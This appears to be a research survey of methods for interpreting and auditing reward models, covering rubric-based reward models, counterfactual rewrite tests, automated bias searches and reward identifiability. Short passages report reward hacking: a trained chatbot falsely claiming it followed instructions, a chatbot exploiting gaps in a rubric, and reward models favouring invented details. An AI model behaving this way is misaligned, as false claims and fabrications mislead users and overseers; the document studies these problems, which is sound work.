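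The bank matches the human rubrics in accuracy, but the two disagreed on 26.8% of the RubricBench pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The human rubric picked the response that contained the rewritten text. The bank picked a bulleted list of suggestions because it had criteria for structure and coherence but none for whether the response had done the task.

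An appendix reports that using only the top criterion for each prompt gave 81.5% on RubricBench. The selector picked the 159 criteria about code 32 times in total, the 27 about science and math only twice, and the 33 about safety 14,603 times. Accuracy on code and science pairs was still above 82%, so criteria about other things must have decided nearly all of them. The total number of selections is also puzzling, because six criteria for each of 1,147 pairs would make only 6,882, and the paper reports 45,693. Relying on one criterion per prompt would make most decisions easy to explain, but until these numbers are explained, we can't assume that the criteria shown are the reasons for a decision.

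### Criteria written for one pair

A rubric can also be specific to a single comparison. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) first tested how much such rubrics affect a judge's accuracy. A small language model wrote several rubrics for each of 300 hard pairs, and GPT-5 graded the rubrics. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy was 61.0% with no rubric, 74.7% with the good rubrics and 49.3% with the bad ones. GPT-5's grades depended partly on whether a rubric separated the better response from the worse one, so good rubrics were bound to help somewhat. The drop with bad rubrics is more informative, because it shows that a rubric can lead a judge to the wrong answer.

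C2 uses preference labels to train one model to write better rubrics and another to reject bad ones. For each labeled pair, it generates 16 rubrics and measures how each one changes the judge's probability for the preferred response. Suppose the judge gives that response a 40% probability without a rubric. A rubric counts as helpful if it raises the probability above 50%, and as misleading if it lowers it below 40%. The rubric writer learns to produce the helpful kind. The judge learns to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing a response, and ignores the misleading ones.

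In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a large language model examine each response in a pair separately and quote evidence for its strengths and faults. The model then wrote a short rubric explaining why one response was preferred. The researchers used 3,000 of these examples to train a smaller model to write rubrics for new pairs.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one readable document, called a meta-rubric, for all comparisons. It contains instructions for writing rubrics, including which criteria to put first and which faults to treat as unacceptable. For each pair of responses, an unmodified language model identifies how the two differ and writes weighted criteria that follow the meta-rubric. It then compares the responses on each criterion, and a program adds up the results. The researchers improved the meta-rubric by testing edited versions on about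 2,000 labeled pairs, but the model writes the criteria for each pair without access to any labels.

The table compares these methods with the best ordinary reward model in each paper. Each figure is an average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Benchmarks | Rubric-based method | Ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Support Vector Rubrics* | RubricBench | 82.8 | 61.0 |
| *Support Vector Rubrics* | RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench | 87.2 | 90.3 |
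| CDRRM | RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| Open Rubric System | RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench, PPE (Chinese part) | 89.4 | 84.3 |
| C2 | RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2, JudgeBench | 78.5 | none reported |

Kawabata and Sugawara compare C2 only with a reward model that reasons in words before it decides, which averaged 74.7%.

CDRRM's lead over ordinary reward models depends on which ones are compared. Most of the lead comes from RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers style over substance. CDRRM scored 87.6% there, and the ordinary model with the best average scored 70.9%. On RewardBench, an older benchmark, the same ordinary model beat CDRRM by 95.1% to 92.8%. The comparison also leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored 92.8% on RM-Bench in Jia and colleagues' tests. The rubric methods are competitive with ordinary reward models, but their advantage is very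 large only on RubricBench, whose creators chose pairs with surface features that mislead judges.

### Keeping only the rubrics that give the known answer

Most of these methods depend on filtering the rubrics they generate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, showed a language model a prompt and two responses, told it which one people preferred, and had it write a rubric. They then gave the same model the rubric and the pair without the label, and kept the rubric only if the model picked the preferred response. CDRRM does the same.

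The filter removes some bad rubrics, but passing it is weak evidence that a rubric is good. If a judge got 75% of pairs right with no rubric and completely ignored irrelevant rubrics, three quarters of the irrelevant rubrics would pass. C2 avoids this problem by comparing the judge's decisions with and without each rubric.

A rubric can also pass because it contains the answer. In one of CDRRM's examples, a geometry problem, the rubric requires the response to reach the correct value, 1 + √2. Another rubric forbids a summary that stops mid-sentence, which is what the losing response did. These criteria are reasonable for their pairs but reveal much less about what people generally prefer, since a writer who knows the winner can find some fault in almost any loser.

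Repeated attempts make a rubric more likely to pass the check by luck. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which works with generated images, rewrites a rubric that fails the check and discards it only after a set number of attempts. If a worthless rubric has an even chance of passing each time, it has a 94% chance of passing at least once in four tries, so a careless label is likely to end up with a rubric that justifies it.

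The discarded pairs may matter more to an auditor than the ones that remain. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a model wrote each rubric from the prompt, without seeing the responses or the label, and then scored the two responses separately. Of 41,388 pairs, 73.2% passed the filter. Of the pairs that failed, 74.2% did so because the rubric favored the response labeled as worse, which amounts to about one in five of all pairs.

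Some of those labels are probably wrong, and some of the rubrics are probably bad. But people may also have rewarded something in these pairs that nobody would put in a rubric, such as flattery or a longer answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the same labels could learn those preferences. After filtering, the rubrics agree with every remaining label, so the dataset makes people's choices look more principled than they were.

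Reinforcement learning can make the same problem worse. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues train a rubric writer and a judge in turn, rewarding the writer only when the judge picks the labeled winner. The reward does not depend on whether the rubric suits the task. When Liu and Wang tried a similar step on their own rubric writer, its accuracy on preference pairs went up, but its rubrics agreed less with expert-written ones.

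### Training a chatbot on the rubrics

A rubric that predicts preference labels well may still be a poor reward, because training pushes a chatbot toward whatever scores highest. Support Vector Rubrics does not test its rubrics as training rewards. It only shows that its rubric bank still reaches 79.7% on RubricBench when the judge scores each response alone, which would make the bank convenient to use as a reward.

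Kawabata and Sugawara used each reward model to choose among responses to 20,000 prompts, then trained a chatbot to prefer the chosen responses. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, a chatbot based on Qwen3-8B beat the reference answers 40.9% of the time when trained on C2's choices and 38.2% when trained on the reasoning reward model's choices. For a weaker starting model, the figures were 25.0% and 19.0%.

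Jia and colleagues replaced an ordinary reward model with their rubric system during reinforcement learning and kept everything else the same. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 68.4 to 71.3. Most of the gain came from JudgeMark, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on another benchmark fell by a point, so the average makes the improvement look more general than it was.

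Liu and Wang trained chatbots on several rubric-based reward models. The most accurate of the models that compare responses in pairs still produced a chatbot that did worse on an instruction-following test than before training. This chatbot claimed to have followed its instructions, and a judge that reads such a claim may believe it. Liu and Wang's own judge can run short programs to check things like word counts, which makes such claims less useful to the chatbot.

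A better judge does not fix a rubric that omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a chatbot against a rubric and had strong models compare it with the version before training. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained chatbot, while judges without a rubric preferred the earlier version. Rubrics that come from comparing two responses are especially likely to have such gaps, because no criterion will mention a fault that both responses share, such as an invented reference.

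### When every prompt has its own rubric

Criteria written for a specific prompt or pair of responses tend to predict preferences better. When Jia and colleagues had their system write criteria from the prompt alone, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.2% on RewardBench 2 and from 82.3% to 75.5% on the Chinese comparisons. However, because these criteria change from case to case, no one can read the whole reward any more.

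The 30,310 rubrics that survived Liu and Wang's filter have an average of 4.9 criteria each, or about 148,500 in total. Reading them at ten seconds per criterion would take more than 400 hours, and the model would still write a new rubric for each new prompt. An auditor can use a rubric to check why one response beat another, but not whether the reward generally favors confident guesses over admitted uncertainty. One rubric might reasonably require a direct answer to a trivia question while another requires caution on a medical question, so a general lean toward guessing would show up only in counts over thousands of rubrics. Those counts would need a method of sorting criteria into themes, which is again the problem of extracting principles.

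The bank in Support Vector Rubrics has 1,024 criteria averaging 15 words each, so a person could read them all in about an hour, but the network that selects which ones apply to a prompt is not readable. People can read the meta-rubric in Open Rubric System and edit it without retraining anything. An unmodified language model then turns the meta-rubric's instructions into criteria for each pair, so an auditor can read all the instructions but only a sample of the criteria.

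## Testing principles by rewriting responses

ARGO's rubrics agreed with a reward model on about 76% of pairs, but this kind of fidelity doesn't show that the reward model uses the features in the rubrics. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, regardless of formatting. Suppose also that 80 of 100 answers with bulleted lists are correct, but only 40 of 100 answers without lists. If we randomly pair answers with lists and answers without them, the answer with the list wins 86% of the pairs in which the scores differ. The principle "Prefer bulleted lists" would therefore have high fidelity to the reward model, even though lists have no effect on its scores.

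A counterfactual test avoids this mistake. If researchers added a list to an answer and left the content alone, the invented model's score would not move. Over many prompts and responses, the quantity to estimate is

effect of A = average of [R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A)],

where *R* is the reward model's score, *x* a prompt, and *A* the feature. The two versions of response *y* differ only in *A*. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that this is the average treatment effect, the quantity that a drug trial estimates. Removing a feature from responses that have it can matter more or less than adding it to responses that lack it, so they also estimate the two directions separately.

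### Rewrites that change too much

Researchers usually have a language model write the second version, and it tends to change other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever feature it is supposed to edit. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a feature that should not matter, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. This is what happened to one of them:

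| Version of the review | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a consonant | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again to start with a vowel | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o has tidied both. The RATE method always compares the two rewrites.

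As the researchers put typos in a larger share of the words, the simple difference in averages and the single-rewrite estimate both fell further below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. They also tested a program that rates how positive a text is, whose ratings should not depend on length. As they selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive, the simple difference in averages changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate changed slightly, and RATE's estimate did not change.

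Reber and colleagues' proof that RATE gives the correct average effect needs two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature being tested is present. Typo correction fits both assumptions fairly well, but other side effects may not. For example, a rewriter that has to make an answer longer will often add information, and one that has to shorten it will cut some. The second rewrite doesn't cancel that difference, so RATE would count the information as part of the effect of length. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions and recommend reading the rewrites.

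On real reward models, the simple difference in averages was much larger than RATE's corrected estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artifact of careless measurement.

That conclusion is probably too broad. For each of a set of grade-school math questions, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average), and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477 words). A reward model with no length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. The rates differed for all five models they tested. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often, so padding alone could make them prefer a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues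 trace this drop to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected it.

Some features can be tested without a rewriter. To test for a bias against uncertainty, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer had this opening. Adding a fixed phrase has no side effects to cancel, but few principles can be tested this way.

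### Searching for features that a model should not reward

RATE tests a feature that someone has already thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) also uses language models to propose the features. It counts a feature *A* as a bias if the reward model prefers it, meaning the average reward difference above is positive, but a strong LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version with *A* less than half the time.

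Their search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as requests for the chatbot's opinion of politicians:

1. **Propose.** Six open models answer prompts on the topic. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their rewards, and proposes features that might explain the rewards. The program turns the rewards upside down and asks what the low-scoring answers have in common, which steers the model toward undesirable features.
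2. **Test.** Another language model adds each feature to sampled answers with as few changes as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the edited answers with the originals.
3. **Select.** The program keeps the features with the best combination of a high reward difference and a low win rate with the judge.
4. **Vary.** A language model writes four variations on each surviving feature, and they go back to step 2.
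5. **Validate.** After five rounds of testing, the program checks the finalists on new prompts, with rewriters from three different companies.

Wang and colleagues ran this on Skywork-V2-8B, which was then first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They manually removed duplicates and features that people would not find undesirable, leaving 17 candidates from seven topics. On another set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

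The table shows four of those 10 and, in the last row, one that failed. The ranges cover the three rewriters.

| Feature | Topic | Average reward difference | Judge prefers the version with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2 |
| Quotes a named official or agency, with no citation | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8 to 18 |
| Claims to learn continuously | The chatbot's own consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11 to 12 |
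| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17 to 26 |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.88 to 0.96 | 50 |

The triple spaces are the strangest result. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% predicted chance that the answer with triple spaces wins, but the judge picked it 2% of the time.

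The search found the triple-spacing feature indirectly. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, so the model proposed "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model gave lower scores for typos and for the next variation, repeated words. It gave higher scores for the variation after that, extra spacing, which the search then developed into triple spacing. A program that tested only its first guesses would not have found this feature. Wang and colleagues also compared their search with one that tested the same number of candidates without rounds of improvement. The search with the most rounds did best, though they ran each version only once.

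The preference for triple spaces also depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues measured it on all 20 topics and found it positive on 13 and negative on seven, ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average is only about +0.07, so a test on a mixture of prompts would have found almost no preference. The effect of some ordinary formatting varies too. Adding a list raised the reward by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. Whether the model prefers lists therefore depends on the prompts, and most of the principles in earlier sections don't specify which prompts they apply to.

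### Made-up details

The uncited quotations come from a set of prompts about events that never happened. One prompt asked whether an update to a video game had secretly let PlayStation 5 and PC players play together, and a model replied that it couldn't verify this. The rewriter added an invented statement from the game's developer. Edits like this raised the reward by more than a point on average.

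Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote a more general feature themselves, which was adding specific, false details about the fictitious event that are not obviously wrong. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance that the reward model prefers the response containing them. The judge preferred that response only 15.6% of the time. They suggest that this may be one reason why RLHF makes chatbots more convincing without making them more accurate. A search can also return a narrow case of a wider bias, so someone still has to read the examples and work out what they have in common.

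Some of the other results may arise simply because the reward model prefers longer responses. In several of the printed examples, the original answer is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the edit adds a sentence about seeing a mental health professional or about how people get caught. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same refusals would test whether the content matters. The search also uses the single-rewrite comparison that Reber and colleagues criticized. However, its prompt tells the rewriters not to fix mistakes, and results that hold for several rewriters are less likely to come from one rewriter's habits.

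The definition of a bias also leaves things out. "Hope this helps!" reliably earned almost a full point, but it didn't count as a bias because the judge was indifferent to it. A feature that the judge wrongly likes wouldn't count either, so if Claude and the reward model both favor a confident tone more than they should, this method can't find that bias.

### How many biases does the search miss?

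None of the other methods in this report gives a good estimate of what it misses, because nobody has a full list of what a reward model has learned. Wang and colleagues came closer than most to such an estimate by planting biases and checking whether their program detected them.

They chose three features that a simple program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They added a fixed bonus to an ordinary reward model's score whenever a response had the chosen feature. In a second copy of the model, which stood in for the judge, they subtracted the same amount. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a score. They then ran the first step of the search and checked whether it proposed the planted feature.

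For the "Sure" opening, the step still proposed relevant features even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This is a little suspicious, since the rewards then contained almost no information about the feature. Wang and colleagues conclude that the language model also proposes features that do not separate high scores from low ones. It probably suggests openings and formatting because they are easy to notice. That does no harm in the full search, where later steps test every proposal, but it makes the experiment a weak test of whether the program can detect a bias from the scores.

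Success depended much more on how common the feature was, and was highest when a fair share of the responses had the feature and a fair share did not. The model can't notice a feature that no response has. Each condition had only ten trials, so if the observed success rate was 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

The experiment covers only the first step. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so a one-step search would have missed the paper's most surprising bias. Nobody has planted a rare feature to measure how often the later rounds find one. Wang and colleagues think they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases, but they don't think they have found all the others, since 13 of the 20 topics produced nothing. That seems fair for visible formatting, but it is harder to be confident about traits like sycophancy, which a simple program can't plant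 or detect.

### Training an explainer on edits

RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, explains a reward model's individual decisions, whereas the two methods described so far look for general tendencies. Given a prompt, two responses, and which one the reward model scored higher, it writes short descriptions of behaviors that might explain the difference in scores, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

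Its training starts with imitation. A small language model learns from 4,825 examples in which GPT-4o had written the explanations. It then writes several candidate explanations for each of 4,000 new pairs, and another model tests every candidate with two edits:

- **Add:** put the behavior into the lower-scoring response. The score should rise.
- **Remove:** take it out of the higher-scoring response. The score should fall.

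The program collects the candidates that pass both tests and an equal number that don't, then trains the explainer to write more like the first group. Before the rewriter edits a response, a language model marks the short phrases that show the behavior, so that the rewriter can change only those.

He and colleagues evaluated explainers of three sizes on 300 new pairs for each reward model, with three explanations per pair. In a further test, shown in the last column, a language model read one explanation and both responses, then chose the response that better fit the explanation. The explanation passed if the model chose the response with the higher reward. The ranges cover the three explainers, and all figures are percentages.

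| Reward model | Explanations from | Add works | Remove works | Both work | Points to the right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8B) | RewardExplainer | 59–65 | 55–59 | 44–48 | 89–92 |
| FsfairX (8B) | GPT-4o | 46 | 44 | 36 | 75 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | RewardExplainer | 53–59 | 46–52 | 38–41 | 82–86 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | GPT-4o | 50 | 44 | 35 | 79 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | RewardExplainer | 56–61 | 53–57 | 43–45 | 87–88 |
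| RM-Mistral (7B) | GPT-4o | 49 | 47 | 38 | 77 |

Training on the edits clearly helped, but most explanations still failed at least one of the two edits. The test is also fairly lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both.

### Right about the winner, wrong about the reason

The best explainer for FsfairX pointed to the right response 92% of the time, but only 48% of its explanations passed both edits. So at least 43% of its explanations pointed to the right response but failed at least one edit.

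The explainer is told which response scored higher before it writes the explanation, and the test in the last column uses the same pair, so any true description of how the winner differs from the loser will pass. In the invented example at the start of this section, "uses a bulleted list" would identify the winner in most pairs but fail every edit. The last column therefore measures whether the explanations describe the responses correctly. Only the edits test whether the reward model responds to the features described.

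A failed edit doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, though. The rewriter may have edited clumsily, or the behavior may raise the reward only in combination with something else. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the user asks how many legs a MacBook has. The better response explains that it is a laptop and has none, while the other says that it typically has four. Their scores differ by 6.7 points, and three behaviors were proposed to explain the gap. Adding them to the worse response one at a time raised its score by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points, or 12.8 in total, nearly twice the gap. Removing them from the better response lowered its score by only 3.3 points in total. All three explanations passed both edits, but the reward isn't a sum of separate contributions from each behavior, and these numbers don't show how much each one contributed. Adding a behavior to a wrong answer may also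 have corrected it, which would explain the large gains.

In another example, which is more useful to an auditor, the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The higher-scoring response works through the problem step by step and gets 24, while the lower-scoring one gives only the answer 4. RewardExplainer attributes the preference partly to the step-by-step explanation. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the second raised its score by 1.3. Both answers are wrong, so in this case the reward model rewarded the appearance of reasoning.

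### Using the explanations to repair a reward model

He and colleagues then tried to remove some of the biases they found. They collected explanations that passed both edits on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label, and had GPT-5.5 group them. For RM-Mistral, this produced six suspicious behaviors:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- restating the user's details
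- broadening the scope beyond the question
- assertive wording
- adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges

GPT-4o then wrote these behaviors into responses that people had already rejected. The researchers kept a rewritten pair only if the preferred response was still better. They fine-tuned each reward model on an even mix of the new pairs and ordinary preference data, and fine-tuned another copy on the same amount of ordinary data alone for comparison. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial tricks, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

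| Benchmark | Reward model | Before | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RewardHackBench | RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RewardHackBench | Skywork-V2 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| JudgeBiasBench | RM-Mistral | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBiasBench | Skywork-V2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
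| JudgeBench | FsfairX | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| JudgeBench | RM-Mistral | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| JudgeBench | Skywork-V2 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. But on JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. The gains for Skywork-V2, initially the strongest of the three models, were about a point or less and may be noise.

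The filter keeps a targeted pair only if the suspicious behavior appears in the losing response and not in the winning one. A model trained on these pairs could therefore learn that the behavior is bad in itself, much as the newer models in Fein and colleagues' tests had come to penalize length. Uncertainty ranges are the obvious concern, because reward models already tend to penalize honest expressions of doubt. The ordinary data in the mixture should reduce this risk, but the three benchmarks would not necessarily detect the problem.

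### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Searches like these test only what a language model proposes. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead tested every possible reply, which was feasible because they limited replies to a single token (a word or fragment of a word). They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That is about 256,000 replies for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

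This method needs no rewriter or list of candidate features, and it misses nothing within its domain. But that domain is limited to very short replies, because Gemma's vocabulary already allows about 65 billion two-token replies. For longer replies, Christian and colleagues switched to an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It finds replies with extreme scores, many of them ungrammatical, but can't guarantee that they are the most extreme.

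Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma gave top scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highly and gave its lowest scores mostly to scraps of computer code. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. Out of more than 7,000 topics, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the visitors and 6,591st on average among the reward models. The researchers suspect that names of groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe responses that annotators reject, so rejecting hateful text may have taught the models to give low scores to the groups it was about.

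### Values that came from somewhere else

Christian and colleagues noticed that the choice of base model, the language model that developers turn into a reward model, helped explain which reward models agreed with each other. In a follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the same team used 54 versions of the question, along with word lists that psychologists had validated for two kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills", and "communion" covers relationships, with words like "family" and "friends".

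Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect values. On average, though, even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens.

These reward models had different developers and training data, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from a small Llama and a small Gemma and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then held steady. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to mostly close the gap. Reward models that other researchers had trained on over 630,000 pairs still had a large gap, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's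 abilities and may have preserved its values too. Before any preference training, the Llama and Gemma language models already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the same words.

A method that uses only the preference data, such as Inverse Constitutional AI or WIMHF, would extract the same principles for both of the team's reward models, because both were trained on the same data. Only tests on the reward models themselves can reveal that one leans toward freedom and the other toward love, and scoring one-word replies is a crude test of this kind. The researchers had some evidence that the pattern carries over to somewhat longer replies, but a developer can't predict from a preference for the word "freedom" how the model will score a page of career advice.

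## Why one set of preferences fits several sets of principles

Rewriting a response shows whether a feature changes a reward model's score, but not why people made the choices that the model learned from. More labels of the same kind may not reveal their reasons either, because quite different lists of principles can predict the same choices about equally well.

### When the better answer is usually the longer one

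Suppose annotators label 100 pairs and always choose the more accurate answer, which is also the longer one in 90 of the pairs. The rule "choose the longer answer" then reproduces 90% of the labels, although nobody chose an answer for its length. On prompts where length and accuracy are unrelated, the same rule would pick the more accurate answer only 50% of the time.

The true principle, which prefers the more accurate answer, matches all 100 labels if applied perfectly. But an LLM judge might recognize the more accurate answer only 85% of the time, while it can compare lengths almost perfectly. The true principle would then score 85%, and the wrong one, based on length, would score 90%. A method that ranks principles by how many labels they match would therefore put length first.

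The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this problem the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. The effect occurs when many different models of the same data have about the same error. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for an equation, and many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations, in which only one variable appears in more than one equation. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

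Findeis and colleagues cite Breiman's effect as a limitation of their constitutions. Clifford and colleagues found cases of it in which different language models used the same dataset to write constitutions that differed in content but reached similar accuracy.

Reward models trained on the same labels can differ too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten of them on the same data, and they disagreed substantially about how much better the preferred reply was. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data diverged on unfamiliar data. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more with each other, so comparing several reward models built on one base model will understate how many explanations fit the labels.

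*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of equally good models. That objection is serious if someone presents the explanation as a finding about annotators, but it matters much less to a developer who is about to train a chatbot against a particular reward model and needs to know what that model rewards.

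When several explanations fit the labels equally well, the labels don't determine which one a network learns, and it may tend to learn simple surface features. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped half the labels at random, which left no information in them. The reward model's scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

A rule that works only because two features occur together can also do harm in training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a mix of true quality and a spurious feature. It gives an example in which RLHF makes a chatbot give acceptable answers less often, even though the reward looked predictive in training.

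The remedy is to collect pairs in which the features favor different answers. In the example, only 10 of the 100 pairs distinguish accuracy from length. If people labeled 50 more pairs in which the accurate answer was the shorter one, the accuracy rule would get all 50 right and the length rule none. The rewrites used in counterfactual tests can supply such pairs if people label them, but only for features researchers already suspect matter.

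### Different rewards, same choices

Even if everyone followed a single principle, it could not be read directly from a reward model's scores. The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices from score differences, and annotators nearly always compare replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every reply to every medical question changes none of the predicted choices. An auditor therefore can't infer anything about what people prefer from the fact that medical replies score highly. SARM, the reward model built on sparse autoencoder features, puts a positive weight on calculations and programming. That weight may partly be a similar offset, because it cancels out whenever both replies activate the feature equally.

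In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the general theory for agents that act over several steps and collect a reward at each one. Assuming unlimited data, they asked which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged.

Suppose a chatbot can either answer at once or ask a clarifying question first and then answer. A reward that comes one step later counts for 90% as much. Here are two invented reward functions:

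| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0 | 0.45 |
| Answer after asking | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total for asking, then answering | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The totals match because 0 + 0.9 × 1 and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 are both 0.9. People who compare whole conversations would make the same choices under either reward. But someone reading the first reward would extract the principle "give the best answer", while someone reading the second would conclude that clarifying questions are good in themselves.

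The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping, which assigns a number to every state, here 0.5 for the moment after the question and 0 for the start and the end. Each step's reward increases by 0.9 times the number of the state it leads to and decreases by the number of the state it leaves. These changes cancel over a whole conversation.

Skalse and colleagues list the changes to a reward function that each kind of data cannot reveal. An episode here is a complete run, such as a whole conversation.

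| Data | Undetectable changes to the reward |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry choices between any stretches of behavior | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Bradley-Terry choices between whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same number for every starting state, and rewards for steps that no episode can reach |
| Error-free choices between whole episodes | All of the above, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and possibly more |
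| The best behavior | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

Behavior alone reveals the least. In the example, asking first is best because 0.9 is more than 0.6. It would still be best if answering at once earned −5, so we can't tell from watching an ideal chatbot whether a hasty answer is slightly worse or much worse.

Error-free choices contain less information about rewards than noisy ones. If people choose *a* over *b* 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a gap of about 1 point between their rewards, but if they always choose *a*, the gap could be any size. The size matters when outcomes are uncertain. With rewards of 3, 2 and 0, a certain 2 is better than a coin toss between 3 and 0, but if the 3 were a 10, the coin toss would be better even though the order of the rewards would be the same. Inferring the gap from noisy choices depends on people's errors following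 the assumed formula, with a known amount of noise, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data won't match it exactly.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless for ordinary training. Skalse and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry choices are enough to find the best behavior in the environment where people made them. Extracting principles from a reward is harder, because equivalent rewards can suggest different principles.

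The ambiguity also becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose researchers infer a reward by watching an agent send emails, half of which get a reply. A reward of 1 for every email and a reward of 2 for every email that gets a reply both average 1 per email, so both explain the agent's behavior. If only 10% of emails get a reply in a new setting, the first reward still averages 1 per email, but the second averages 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred this way can be wrong by any amount wherever the probabilities of outcomes have changed.

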